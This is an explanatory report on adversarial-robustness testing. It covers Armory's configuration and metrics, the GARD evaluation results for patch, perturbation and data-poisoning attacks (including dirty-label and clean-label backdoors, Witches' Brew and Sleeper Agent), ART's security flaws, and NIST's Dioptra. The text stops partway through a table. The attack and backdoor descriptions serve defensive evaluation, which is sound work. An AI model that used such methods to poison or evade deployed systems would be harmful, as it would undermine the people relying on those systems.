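Armory's *Measurement Overview* explains the `metric` fields. The `task` field sets the performance measure, here the share of correct labels, which Armory calculates for both the original and the attacked images. The `perturbation` field sets the measure of how much the attack changed each image, here `linf`, the largest change to any pixel value. If `linf` is close to zero, the attack barely altered the images, perhaps because someone entered the budget on the wrong scale.

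The `means` field makes Armory save the average over all images, while `record_metric_per_sample` makes it save the result for each one. If both are false, Armory stops with an error because it would have nothing to save. Individual results take up more space, but they let a tester who runs several attacks use a stricter score, which counts an image as robust only if the model labeled it correctly under every attack. DeepSec had averaged over attacks instead.

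When `profiler_type` is set to "basic", Armory records the processor time that the model and the attack use, which DARPA had asked teams to measure. The `sysconfig` fields control whether the run uses graphics processors, and which ones.

### From the container to the attack

Armory normally runs each test inside a Docker container, a package that holds a program and the libraries it needs. Containers let people run a test with the same versions of Python, PyTorch and other software, even if their computers have different versions installed. The `docker_image` field in the configuration selects the container. According to Armory's *Docker*, the container can read and write certain folders on the user's computer, including those for datasets, saved models and outputs. The results therefore remain after Armory removes the container.

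Inside the container, a program called a scenario reads the configuration and runs the test. It first runs any setup code listed under `user_init`, such as code that adds a custom measurement, and then loads the data and the model. CIFAR-10 belongs to Armory's image-classification scenario, where the baseline model is a basic convolutional network, a common type of image classifier. The repository has Keras and PyTorch versions of this model, as a copy on uithub shows, and a checksum file for detecting damaged or altered downloads of the dataset.

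For each batch of images, the scenario first runs a benign pass, in which it gives the model the original images, `x`, and records the predictions, `y_pred`, alongside the correct labels, `y`. It then runs the ART attack to make the altered images, `x_adv`, and records the model's predictions on them, `y_pred_adv`.

A sample timing report from Armory's documentation shows how the two layers work together in an FGSM attack. Armory calls the attack's main function in ART, which calls the Keras wrapper's `loss_gradient`, which in turn calls Keras and TensorFlow. The attack takes 0.063 seconds, of which 0.052 are spent computing the gradient. PGD repeats the gradient calculation at every step, so an attack with many steps takes much longer.

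If the configuration includes a defense, Armory applies it through ART. For image classification, Armory's *Scenarios* lists JPEG compression as the baseline defense. JPEG compression is much easier to beat than adversarial training, DARPA's example of a baseline, so using it as the baseline can raise a new defense's DIBD.

GARD's main measures require more than one run. DFOM takes two, one without a defense and one with the new defense. DIBD needs a third run with the baseline defense. All other settings have to stay the same across runs. Many of Armory's configuration files come in "defended" and "undefended" pairs for this purpose.

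### How Armory records the results

Armory's developers modeled its measurement system on Python's logging tools. A probe is a line of code that captures a value, such as the current batch of images, during a test. A meter calculates a metric from captured values, and a writer sends the result to a file or the screen. A central hub connects them.

The documentation illustrates this with a meter that adds two values, a and b. When a probe supplies 2 and 5, the meter records 7. If the probe then supplies a new value of 3 for a, the meter records nothing until b arrives as 8, and then it records 11. Similarly, in a standard CIFAR-10 run, a meter for accuracy under attack records a result only once it has both the correct labels and the model's predictions on the altered images.

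Armory users can put probes in their own code to see what happens partway through a model. For example, they could measure how much of an attacker's change survives a defense's first processing step. In PyTorch, a probe can attach to a layer without any change to the model's code. Armory's developers had planned the same feature for TensorFlow but had not yet built it.

Armory can calculate some metrics only from the whole test set. Word error rate, the usual measure for speech recognition, is the number of mistakes divided by the number of words spoken. If a model makes one mistake in a two-word clip and one in an 18-word clip, the error rates are 50% and 5.6%, which average about 28%. The overall rate is two mistakes in 20 words, or 10%. Armory gets the overall rate by adding up the mistakes and the words separately before dividing. Mean average precision (mAP), the standard score for object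 detectors, also requires the full set of predictions.

For a targeted attack, Armory scores the predictions on altered images twice, once against the correct labels and once against the attacker's chosen labels. A single success rate would not show both results. If an attacker wants the model to label a cat as a dog and the model answers "ship", the attack has missed its target, but the defense has also failed to preserve the correct answer.

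At the end of the run, Armory saves the metrics as a JSON file in the output folder. By default, it leaves out any record larger than about one megabyte, so a user who wants to keep every altered image, for instance, may have to raise the limit.

### Testing a new model or defense

To test a new model, the user writes a Python function that loads it and returns it in an ART wrapper. In the configuration file, the user then replaces the name of the baseline model's function with the name of this one. The code can stay in the user's working folder, because Armory makes that folder available inside the container. If the model needs software that Armory's containers lack, the user also has to build a custom container.

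A new defense usually takes more work. Armory's developers made all attacks and defenses subclasses of ART's own, so each inherits ART's standard functions and adds or replaces some of them. This lets users swap one defense for another without rewriting the test. If a defense processes images before classification, the user must supply the processing step and, for a white-box attack, a way to compute or approximate that step's gradient. If the defense's inventor writes a poor approximation, the attack on the defense will be weaker.

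Armory's repository includes three tutorials on adaptive attacks. They cover writing a custom attack, replacing the wrapper's gradient function, and attacking a substitute model and then testing the altered images on the real one.

The container made Armory harder to use in some settings. On Mac and Windows computers, Docker's default memory limit was 2 gigabytes, which the developers thought was probably too little. Armory only partly supported running without Docker, and its main command, `armory run`, could do so only on Linux. Users who already had a test program in Python also had to fit it into Armory's scenarios and configuration files, even if they wanted only a metric or a dataset.

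Teams inside the program had trouble too. Notes posted on GitHub Gist in July 2021 describe an attempt to run a submission for GARD's third evaluation. The configuration referred to code in two other repositories, which the writer hoped Armory would download. It did not, and the run failed because a folder was missing. A configuration file is enough to repeat a test only if all the code it refers to is available.

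### The public release of December 2021

DARPA announced the public release of the GARD tools on December 21, 2021. The collection included Armory, ART, Google Research's self-study material and APRICOT, a set of photographs of printed adversarial patches in real scenes. Armory and ART were open source under the permissive MIT license.

Draper compared the release to cryptographers publishing their methods so that others can try to break them. He hoped the same openness would improve defenses for machine learning. People outside GARD could also use the tools to develop new attacks, which DARPA did not let its own teams do.

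Google's self-study material used deliberately broken defenses to address a common mistake. According to DARPA, researchers often expected a defense to work against a wide range of attacks, then found that it failed against slight variations.

The intended users included the military, other government agencies and private companies. Draper said that a related program would address the military's needs more specifically, and he did not present the release as a finished test for military systems.

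### ART and Armory in 2026

ART still has many users, although its development has slowed. pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists version 1.20.1, from July 7, 2025, as the latest release. In June 2026 the site counted 1.9 million total downloads, about 27,700 of them in the previous 30 days. These figures include downloads by automated testing software, so the number of people using ART is much smaller. OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, which tracked the repository, lists the last code change as December 12, 2025.

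ART 1.20.0 added support for recent versions of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors. It also removed support for TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, along with any attacks that worked only with them, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*. Some of Armory's baseline models use the older TensorFlow style, so anyone repeating an early GARD test may need an older version of ART.

ART's own security became a problem in May 2026. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists three flaws in ART's component for Kubeflow, a system that runs machine-learning jobs as a series of steps. The flaws affect versions through 1.20.1, and each has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-31228 Detail*, an entry in NIST's database of software vulnerabilities, the component runs certain text settings as Python code without checking them, so an attacker who controls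 those settings can take over the computer. Another flaw has the same cause but involves different settings.

The remaining flaw is more relevant to people who test other people's models. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail*, the component loads model files in a way that lets hidden code run, so someone could attack a tester by submitting a malicious model. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-31229* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, dates the flaw's publication to May 12. A month later, version 1.20.1 was still the latest release, so ART's maintainers had not yet released a version with a fix. The flaws should not affect users who only call ART's attacks and defenses from their own programs, because that does not require the Kubeflow component.

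The original Armory is no longer under active development. Its last code change was on January 19, 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, and the repository had 73 open issues in 2025. It attracted far less attention than ART, with 183 GitHub stars compared with about 6,000. According to a notice on PyPI's *Adversarial Robustness Test Bed*, Two Six Technologies renamed it GARD-Armory and intends it only for teams in the program. The notice directs everyone else to armory-library, a rewritten version that users can import into their own Python programs.

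## What the GARD evaluations measured and found, 2020–2024

GARD's teams submitted their defenses in numbered evaluation rounds, and Two Six Technologies kept adding scenarios to Armory to test them. The release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed* link Armory versions to rounds, up to an eighth in October 2023.

| Round | Armory version | Some of what the developers added |
|---|---|---|
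| 1 | 0.11 | An updated scenario for poisoned training data |
| 3 | 0.13.4 | Patches at random positions in an image |
| 5 | 0.15 | Remade driving scenes, attacks on depth data, a poisoning attack called Witches' Brew |
| 6 | 0.16 | Tracking of several pedestrians at once, scenes viewed from above, poisoned audio |
| 7 | 0.17–0.18 | Stronger patch attacks, poisoned training data for object detectors |
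| 8 | 0.19 | A general-purpose patch attack |

No release names the second or fourth round. The first simulated driving scenes arrived in version 0.14, between the third round and the fifth.

For many scenarios, Armory's developers published the scores of a standard model with and without a standard defense. Most of these defenses compress the input, as a JPEG for images or an MP3 for sound. They served as baselines for the teams to beat and were not the best defenses that GARD produced. Armory's tables do not list DFOM, the share of lost accuracy that a defense recovers, but they contain the scores needed to calculate it. For object detectors and trackers, the calculations below replace accuracy with the task's usual score.

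### Digital attacks on satellite images, video and speech

One of the first scenarios used RESISC-45, a collection of overhead images of 45 kinds of scene. Armory describes a hypothetical system that classifies these images in real time while an operator watches passively or not at all. Attackers had to prepare one "universal" change in advance and apply it to every image, to imitate the conditions of a physical attack. By June 2020, the scenario's rules called for black-box, white-box and adaptive attacks on the teams' defenses. DARPA's solicitation had listed white-box attacks as an addition for the final phase, so the evaluators planned them earlier than it suggested.

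The baseline model, a DenseNet-121 network, labeled 93% of unattacked images correctly. A faint universal perturbation reduced accuracy to 6%, and a patch covering up to a quarter of the image reduced it to 23%. JPEG compression raised accuracy to 40% against the perturbation but lowered it to 21% against the patch. DFOM is therefore 34/87, or 0.39, against the perturbation and −2/70, or −0.03, against the patch.

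Even the 0.39 is probably too high, because Armory's developers generated the adversarial images against the undefended model and then tested the defended one on them. Carlini criticized the same shortcut in DeepSec. An attacker who took the compression into account would probably lower the score further.

The video scenario used UCF101, a set of clips showing 101 human actions. The baseline model, MARS, correctly labeled 92 of 100 test clips in Armory 0.13.3. The baseline defense was video compression, and its DFOM depended almost entirely on the attack.

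| Attack on UCF101 | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, compressed | DFOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame saliency, budget 0.004 | 0% | 81% | 0.88 |
| Frame saliency, budget 0.015 | 0% | 23% | 0.25 |
| Frame border, 10% of the picture | 0% | 3% | 0.03 |
| Masked PGD, patch covering 10% of the picture | 2% | 1% | −0.01 |
| Flicker, least visible setting | 51% | 44% | −0.17 |

The frame saliency attack makes faint changes to pixels, starting with the frames that most affect the model's output. Compression discards fine detail, so it removes much of a very faint change. Most of this benefit disappears when the attacker can change each pixel about four times as much. Masked PGD is PGD restricted to a patch, and the frame border attack changes only the edges of the picture. Both produce large, bold patterns that compression leaves largely intact. A tester who had run only the weakest saliency attack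 would have concluded that video compression recovers nearly nine-tenths of the lost accuracy.

For speech, Armory used LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded readings, and a recognition model called DeepSpeech 2. Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* reports word error rates. PGD raised the error rate on 100 recordings from 10% to 46% by adding noise with one-hundredth of the power of the speech. MP3 compression raised the error rate under attack to 53% and the rate on clean recordings to 13%. With the signs reversed because lower error rates are better, DFOM is (46 − 53)/(46 − 10), or −0.19.

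The Kenansville attack removes weak frequencies from a recording and needs no access to the model. On 1,000 recordings, it raised the error rate to 27% without a defense and 36% with MP3 compression as the defense, for a DFOM of −0.53. MP3 encoding also removes weak sounds, so it may have added to the attack's effect. All of these figures come from Armory 0.13.3.

Word error rate can understate how much an attack changes the meaning of a transcript. Changing "he is a good person" to "he is a bad person" reverses the meaning, but the error rate is only 20% because just one word in five is wrong. Armory 0.15.0 therefore added a test for contradictions. On 100 clean recordings, with version 0.15.2, 5% of the transcripts contradicted what the speaker had said. PGD raised this to 98% at the loudest noise level, and MP3 compression reduced it only to 96%. With noise at one-hundredth of that power,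 the rate was 53%, and compression reduced it to 34%. MP3 compression helped more against quiet attacks, much as video compression had helped more against faint ones.

### Photographs of printed patches

The digital attacks assumed that an attacker could edit the file that reaches the model. To study attacks on the physical scene, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) at MITRE built APRICOT, a set of 1,011 photographs of printed adversarial patches. They designed 60 patches, one for each combination of ten everyday objects, two shapes and three object detectors: Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet. Each patch was meant to make a detector report an object that was not there, such as an apple or a person. Twenty volunteers photographed the printed patches in public places with their phones, from various distances and angles.

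The designers used expectation over transformation so that the patches would still work when rotated or resized. Before printing the patches, they also tested them digitally by pasting them into ordinary photographs. The table shows the results for patches designed for Faster R-CNN and used against that same detector. A "small" patch covers less than 10% of the picture.

| Result | Pasted in digitally | Printed and photographed |
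|---|---|---|
| Detector reports the attacker's chosen object, all patches | 50% | 17% |
| Detector reports any false object, all patches | 89% | 43% |
| Detector reports the attacker's chosen object, small patches | 7% | 15% |
| Detector reports any false object, small patches | 80% | 41% |

Patch size accounts for much of the apparent large drop in the attack's success after printing, shown in the first two rows. The digital patches covered 5% to 25% of the picture, while the photographed ones generally covered about 2%. Of the 344 photographs in this comparison, 333 had small patches. Among small patches, the printed ones produced the chosen object more often than the digital ones did. The rate for any false object still fell by about half.

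Attacks were less reliable against a different detector. When photographed, patches designed for Faster R-CNN made RetinaNet report the chosen object in 5% of cases and never made SSD do so. Some of the other errors may have been due more to the patch's shape than to its pattern. In the digital tests, detectors often identified square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts.

Braunegg and colleagues also trained a detector to find the patches. They had too few photographs for training, so they pasted new adversarial patches into ordinary images. The detector reached an average precision of 0.94 on APRICOT, counting any box that overlapped a patch reasonably well as correct. But a detector trained on patches of random noise scored almost the same. It had apparently learned to look for brightly colored, highly textured shapes. The researchers warned that an attacker who knew about the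 detector could probably design a patch to avoid it.

Armory included APRICOT, MITRE's set of photographs of adversarial patches, as a scenario. The attacker chose the patterns before the defense existed and cannot change them in the photographs, so every test is a transfer attack. Evaluators could use the photographs to check whether a patch works in the street, but not to measure how well a defense withstands an attacker who has studied it.

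### Green screens for adaptive patches

Armory's next dataset, Dynamic APRICOT (DAPRICOT), got around this by replacing the printed patches with green screens. Photographers recorded 15 scenes with screens of three shapes, from several distances, heights and angles, over 1,000 images in all. Armory can fill the green area with any pattern and adjust it to the recorded lighting, so that it looks roughly like a printed patch. The attacker can then design a new patch for each defense without printing anything.

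Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation* reports results for a Faster R-CNN detector on 100 images, using Armory 0.13.3. Masked PGD made the detector report the attacker's chosen object in 99% of cases, both with and without JPEG compression as a defense. Robust DPatch, which optimizes a patch over varied views, succeeded in 56% of cases without compression and 61% with it.

DAPRICOT's 99% is compatible with APRICOT's 17% because DAPRICOT's patches were not printed and photographed with a phone, and many were probably larger in the image. Rendering the patches let Armory test adaptive attacks but made the tests somewhat less realistic. The later GARD datasets also used rendering.

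### A DFOM of 0.11 on satellite images

xView is a set of satellite images in which a detector has to find vehicles, buildings and other objects of 62 classes. The attacker tries to make it fail by adding a patch of at most 100 by 100 pixels, while the images are between 300 and 500 pixels on a side. Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation* covers a Faster R-CNN detector tested on 100 images with version 0.13.3. Without an attack, its mAP was 0.284, or 0.232 when JPEG compression was on.

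| Attack | Patch, in pixels | mAP under attack, undefended | mAP under attack, with JPEG | DFOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked PGD | 50 × 50 | 0.142 | 0.139 | −0.02 |
| Masked PGD | 75 × 75 | 0.071 | 0.094 | 0.11 |
| Masked PGD | 100 × 100 | 0.076 | 0.092 | 0.08 |
| Robust DPatch | 50 × 50 | 0.193 | 0.184 | −0.10 |
| Robust DPatch | 75 × 75 | 0.184 | 0.146 | −0.38 |
| Robust DPatch | 100 × 100 | 0.173 | 0.165 | −0.07 |

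For the 75-pixel Masked PGD patch, the calculation is:

DFOM = (0.094 − 0.071) / (0.284 − 0.071) = 0.023 / 0.213 ≈ 0.11

The attack cut the detector's score by three-quarters, and JPEG compression recovered about a ninth of the loss. This was the best of the defense's six results. In four of the six, the detector did worse with the defense than without it.

Part of the reason is that compression lowers the detector's accuracy even without an attack. If compression had blocked the 75-pixel patch completely, mAP would still have been at most 0.232, the compressed detector's clean score, and DFOM at most (0.232 − 0.071)/0.213, or 0.76. For Robust DPatch at the same size, the maximum DFOM is 0.48. Both are below DARPA's final goal of 0.95.

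The table also shows that Masked PGD did slightly less damage with a 100-pixel patch than with a 75-pixel patch, even though the larger patch gives the attacker more room. Similar reversals exposed faults in DeepSec, but this gap is only 0.005 on 100 images, so chance or the position of the patches could explain it.

### Simulated streets and moving targets

For driving scenes and tracking, the evaluators used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each scene contains a green screen that Armory fills with a patch, and the simulator supplies exact depth as well as color. The first development set had 165 street images. Because its labels had problems, the developers remade the data for the fifth round and trained new models. The baseline detector's clean mAP was between 0.38 and 0.48 on the first test set and 0.79 on the new one, so scores from the two sets cannot be compared directly.

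Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* report two attacks on the new street scenes, tested on 20 images with Armory 0.15.4. Robust DPatch reduced the color-only detector's mAP from 0.79 to 0.72, while a newer attack, Adversarial Patch, reduced it to 0.38. Adversarial Patch searches more efficiently because it computes gradients through the steps that place the patch in the scene.

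Later attacks were even stronger. For the seventh round, the developers changed how Adversarial Patch updates its pattern. In Armory's results for version 0.18.1, apparently from the overhead scenes, the attack reduced mAP from 0.74 to 0.00 on one set of 25 images and to 0.01 on another. On the first set, the detector also reported 100 false objects per image. That is probably the most it can report, so the false objects seem to have left no room for the real ones.

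Armory's tables include no defended scores for Adversarial Patch on the color-only detector. The attack needs gradients through the whole system in PyTorch, and the developers had not written their JPEG defense in PyTorch. The color-only defense was therefore tested against Robust DPatch, the weaker attack. Even against that attack, JPEG compression lowered the street score from 0.72 to 0.64.

The evaluations also covered object tracking in video. *Physical Adversarial Textures That Fool Visual Object Tracking* (Wiyatno, 2019) had presented posters that make a tracker called GOTURN lose the person it is following. Armory's first tracking scenario used the same idea, with GOTURN following one pedestrian past a simulated poster. The score, mean IoU, is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. On 20 videos, with version 0.15.4, the poster reduced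 the score from 0.52 to 0.15, according to Armory's *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation*. Video compression raised it to 0.17, for a DFOM of 0.05.

### Why the multi-object tracker has a DFOM of −2.0

In the sixth round, the tracker had to follow several pedestrians. The baseline was ByteTrack, which links detections from frame to frame, with a Faster R-CNN detector supplying the detections. Armory scored it with HOTA, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how well a tracker finds people with how well it keeps their identities apart. Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations* give these results for 20 development videos and version 0.16.1:

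| Condition | HOTA, undefended | HOTA, with JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Robust DPatch | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Adversarial Patch | 0.32 | No result |

For Robust DPatch:

DFOM = (0.34 − 0.48) / (0.55 − 0.48) = −0.14 / 0.07 = −2.0

The attack lowered the tracker's score by 0.07, and turning on the defense lowered it by another 0.14. A DFOM of −2.0 means that the defense did twice as much harm as the attack.

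Compression itself caused most of this loss. It lowered HOTA on clean videos by 0.13, almost twice the effect of the patch. The attack lowered HOTA by another 0.08, about as much as it had for the undefended tracker, so compression gave no protection. Even if compression had blocked the patch completely, HOTA would have been 0.42 and DFOM would have been −0.86.

The number is also large partly because the attack was weak, which left a denominator of only 0.07. Dividing by such a small number magnifies every difference. Because the scores are rounded to two decimal places, the true value could be anywhere from about −1.6 to −2.5. Adversarial Patch would have given a denominator of 0.23, but the developers could not run it through the JPEG defense.

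Adversarial Patch lowered the tracker's HOTA score mainly by damaging detection. The score's detection accuracy component fell from 0.49 to 0.18, while its component for linking people between frames fell only from 0.62 to 0.57, so the tracker still linked the remaining detections fairly well.

### Tests with two sensors

DARPA hoped that a model with two kinds of sensor would be harder to deceive, because an attacker would have to fool both in a consistent way. Armory's first such scenario gave little support to this. A model had to identify the local climate zone from So2Sat, a dataset that pairs radar with optical images of the same ground, and the attacker could alter only one of the two. On 1,000 images, with Armory version 0.13.3, a patch covering 5% of either the radar or the optical image reduced accuracy from 58.3% to zero, and accuracy remained at zero with JPEG compression.

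The model processed the two inputs separately and combined them in its last layer. An extreme signal from one input could therefore overwhelm the other, because the design included no check that the two agreed.

The CARLA scenarios paired color data with depth data. In version 0.14.2, the developers added a "robust fusion" model, which combines the two, as a baseline defense. The defended scores for two sensors probably come from this model, because on the overhead scenes they are higher than the undefended scores even without an attack. JPEG compression would be unlikely to produce that improvement. The street results below use 20 images and version 0.15.4. The overhead results use 25 images and version 0.18.1, on a test set for patches that create false objects.

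| Scenes and attack | Clean mAP, undefended | mAP under attack, undefended | mAP under attack, defended | DFOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, Robust DPatch | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Street, Adversarial Patch | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Overhead, Robust DPatch | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 4.0 |
| Overhead, Adversarial Patch | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.26 |

On the street scenes, the defense scored 4.0 against Robust DPatch, above DARPA's second-phase goal of 0.7, but missed the first-phase goal of 0.3 against the stronger attack, where it made the detector worse. The 4.0 is an artifact of the formula. Robust DPatch reduced the undefended model's score by only 0.01, and the defended model happened to score 0.03 higher under attack than the undefended model had without one.

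Adding depth data raised the detector's score on clean street scenes from 0.79 to 0.90. The Adversarial Patch attack lowered the score by 0.40 with both sensors and by 0.41 with color alone, so depth improved the detector's performance but did not make it much harder to attack. The attacker could change the depth readings by up to 3 meters, which may be more than a real patch could achieve.

### Poisoned training data

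Unlike the evasion scenarios, which did not alter the model's training, a poisoning scenario in Armory trains a model on altered data and then tests it. The first poisoning scenario for images trained a small network called MicronNet on a dataset of German traffic signs, which has more than 50,000 pictures in 43 classes. The scenario's premise was that a company keeps retraining its model on data from sources it cannot fully trust.

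Armory's *Poisoning* explains the attacks. In a dirty-label backdoor, as in BadNets, the attacker adds a trigger to some images from a "source" class and relabels them as a "target" class. For audio, the trigger is a short sound such as a whistle or clapping. In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker keeps the labels correct, adds the trigger to images of the target class and slightly weakens their natural features so the model learns to rely on the trigger. Sleeper Agent also keeps the labels correct but hides the trigger during training.

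In a Witches' Brew attack, which needs no trigger, the attacker makes faint changes to training images so that the trained model mislabels a few test images selected in advance. Armory's *Witches' Brew Poisoning* counts the attack as successful on an image only if the model gives it the attacker's chosen label. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, including GARD team leader Tom Goldstein, built a separate poisoning benchmark that bases each score on 100 batches of poisoned examples. Leaderboard entrants must post their poisoned data online so that others can check the results.

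Armory's standard defenses are mostly filters that try to remove poisoned examples before training. One of them, activation clustering, uses the method IBM added to ART in version 0.3.0. The developers also added two filters for comparison. A "perfect filter" removes exactly the examples the attacker altered, which it is given in advance, while a random filter shows how much a defense could achieve by guesswork. Teams can compare their own filter with these two to see how much of the possible benefit it provides.

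For backdoors, Armory reports accuracy on all clean test images, accuracy on clean images from the source class, accuracy on the full test set after the trigger is added to the source-class images, and the share of triggered images that receive the target label. An attacker wants all four numbers to be high. Overall accuracy alone would not reveal the backdoor, because the source class is one of 43 and has little effect on the total.

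A filter can also do harm by removing legitimate but unusual examples. GARD's poisoning group therefore devised two measures of bias. Armory uses a separate model to divide each class into typical examples, C₁, and outliers, C₂. If m counts the examples that the tested model labels correctly, then:

model bias = m(C₁)/|C₁| − m(C₂)/|C₂|

Suppose a class has 900 typical signs and 100 unusual ones, perhaps dirty or badly lit. A model that correctly labels 855 of the typical signs and 70 of the unusual ones has an accuracy of 92.5%, but its bias is 0.95 − 0.70, or 0.25. Filter bias uses the same formula but counts the examples that the filter removes.

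Another measure, filter perplexity, compares the class distribution of the clean examples that a filter wrongly removes with that of all clean examples. Armory's documentation gives the formula as e raised to the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and gives the range as 0 to 1. But KL divergence is never negative, so the formula never gives less than 1. The documentation has probably left out a minus sign in the exponent, which would produce the stated range. For example, if a dataset has two equal classes and a filter wrongly removes examples from only one, the formula gives 2 as written and 0.5 with the minus sign.

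Poisoning results also require careful comparison. The setting `fraction_poisoned` means a share of the source class in a dirty-label test but a share of the whole dataset in a Witches' Brew test. Some versions also had faulty attacks. Version 0.15.3 corrected a scenario that had been giving Witches' Brew an untrained model, which would have left the attack with almost no useful information. A defense tested before that correction could have looked strong only because the attack was broken.

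In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification*, Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2026) consider a dirty-label attack that adds a trigger to recordings of one spoken command. Their defense groups recordings by features that a model learned without labels, so false labels cannot directly influence those features.

### The baselines, the teams and DARPA's goals

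DARPA's DFOM goals for the three phases were 0.3, 0.7 and 0.95. Against patches, JPEG compression stayed below 0.3 in every Armory test with enough figures to calculate DFOM. Its best value was about 0.21, on the overhead CARLA scenes under Robust DPatch. Compression did better against faint changes to pixels, but such attacks made up a smaller part of the later rounds.

The weak baseline also made DIBD misleading, because DIBD divides a new defense's recovery by the baseline's. On xView, JPEG compression made the detector worse in four of the six tests, so a defense that helped in those tests would get a negative DIBD. If a new defense kept mAP at 0.25 under the 75-pixel Robust DPatch attack, its DFOM would be a respectable 0.66, but its DIBD would be 0.066/−0.038, or −1.7.

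DIBD would have been too lenient a measure where the baseline helped only slightly. A defense that kept mAP at 0.20 under the 75-pixel Masked PGD attack would have a DFOM of 0.61, short of the second-phase goal, but a DIBD of 5.6 (0.129/0.023), well above the final goal of 3 for images. Adversarial training, which DARPA gave as an example of a baseline, might have avoided both problems if it recovered more of the loss.

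The funded teams were supposed to do much better than these baselines. Intel Labs' *Object Sensing and Cognition for Adversarial Robustness* is the public code for the defenses that Intel and Georgia Tech submitted to GARD. The instructions explain how to build a Docker image with the team's software and run its defense for UCF101 in Armory. By October 2021, the team had released the finished defenses and was still preparing the training code, so outsiders could rerun the submission but not yet retrain it. The repository also contained a version of ShapeShifter, an attack on object detectors, for vehicles in CARLA.

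The instructions contain no scores, but Armory's baseline shows what the defense would have had to achieve. Masked PGD with a patch covering 10% of the picture reduced the undefended UCF101 model's accuracy from 92% to 2%. A defended model had to label 29% of the attacked clips correctly to meet the first-phase goal, 65% to meet the second-phase goal, and 87.5% to meet the final goal, which was only 4.5 points below the undefended model's accuracy on clean clips.

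Armory's published tables cover only the baseline defenses, so they don't show whether Intel, Georgia Tech or any other GARD team reached those levels. Determining that would require each team's scores against attacks designed for its own defense. A high DFOM from a single attack would not be convincing evidence that a team had met its goal, because on the two-sensor street scenes one defense scored 0.89 against one attack and 0.18 against another.

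## NIST's Dioptra testbed, 2022–2026

GARD's results depended heavily on the attack the evaluators chose. Dioptra helps researchers compare many attacks, defenses and models and keep track of the results. Unlike Armory, which gives its users ready-made scenarios, Dioptra runs experiments that users write themselves and records what went into each one.

### Why a measurement institute built a testbed

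NIST's *Motivation* presents Dioptra as a contribution to metrology, the science of measurement. Researchers had tested many defenses, but usually under a narrow range of conditions. Their results did not show whether a defense that stopped one attack would stop others, or work as well on a different model or dataset. Finding out requires varying the attack, model and dataset, and NIST describes the resulting number of combinations as a "combinatorial explosion".

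DeepSec's 16 attacks and 13 defenses make 208 pairs. With five models and four datasets, that becomes 4,160 combinations. If each attack, defense, model and dataset is written as an interchangeable part, a researcher can test every combination with 38 parts instead of 4,160 separate programs. NIST gave Dioptra a modular design for this reason.

Modular design reduces programming time but not computing time. If each run took half an hour, 4,160 runs would take about 87 days on one machine, or 22 days on four. The full set would also omit any adaptive attack that nobody had written yet.

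### From a cybersecurity center to version 1.1.0

Dioptra began at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), where government staff work with private companies. The center already had some experience with adversarial machine learning. Julian Sexton, who worked there for MITRE, helped write the 2019 draft taxonomy by Tabassi and colleagues and later became one of Dioptra's developers.

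*Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) describes a testbed for security evaluations in which researchers can swap datasets, models, attacks and defenses. A NIST spokesperson told SC Media that open-source development started in 2022. That July, the center showed the testbed to a federal advisory board on information security and privacy (Nextgov, *NIST promotes testbed to address threats targeting ML systems*). The software was still an alpha, an early version for people willing to put up with missing features, and NIST warned that it lacked a robust security model for use inside a large organization.

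NIST released version 1.0.0 of Dioptra on July 26, 2024. It added a web interface, user accounts and a record of every element of an experiment. The release came 270 days after President Joe Biden signed his executive order on AI, which required NIST to help with testing AI models. The order probably influenced the release date, but it was not why NIST built Dioptra, which was at least two years older.

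President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but NIST kept working on Dioptra and released version 1.1.0 thirteen months later. Besides the order, the project had a basis in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that develop or use AI. Dioptra supports the part of the framework that deals with measurement.

NIST changed how it described Dioptra's role. NIST's *Dioptra Test Platform* (2024), the official record of the first full release, describes the software as helping users track "identified AI risks". The project page for version 1.1.0, NIST's *Dioptra*, refers instead to "potential benefits and negative consequences". The list of intended uses stayed the same.

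NIST had also broadened the testbed's purpose. The 2021 description covered only attacks and defenses, but by 2024 Dioptra was for testing any of the qualities that NIST associates with trustworthy AI, including reliability, safety, privacy and fairness. Someone still has to write a test for each quality. The NCCoE said in an announcement for a public talk that it had started with security and resilience and that users could easily add measurements of the others.

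MITRE, a nonprofit that produced datasets and scenarios for GARD, also did much of the work on Dioptra, although the two government testbeds had different sponsors and purposes. The 2024 record lists 15 authors, 11 from MITRE and four from NIST.

NIST put Dioptra 1.0.0 on GitHub in July 2024, although PyPI (2026) dates that version to January 17, 2026. Version 1.1.0 followed on February 19, 2026. It was still the latest version on PyPI in late May, and NIST's online documentation still covered it in June.

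### How Dioptra runs a job

Dioptra consists of several programs that communicate over a network. According to NIST's *Architecture Overview*, they can all run on one laptop or be spread over several machines, with those that have graphics processors doing the heavy computing. SC Media reported that NIST officially tested version 1.0.0 on an NVIDIA server with four graphics processors.

Dioptra's central program is a REST API, an interface that lets other software send it requests over the web. People use it through a website or a Python client library. When a user submits a job, the API puts it in a queue. A worker, which is a Docker container, takes the job from the queue and runs it. The worker then saves the measurements and any files to Dioptra's data storage, which also holds the datasets and trained models.

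Dioptra comes with two CPU workers, one for PyTorch and one for TensorFlow. Users can add GPU workers or build their own. All workers run only Python code.

NIST's *Dioptra Components* defines the parts from which a user assembles an experiment:

| Component | What it is |
|---|---|
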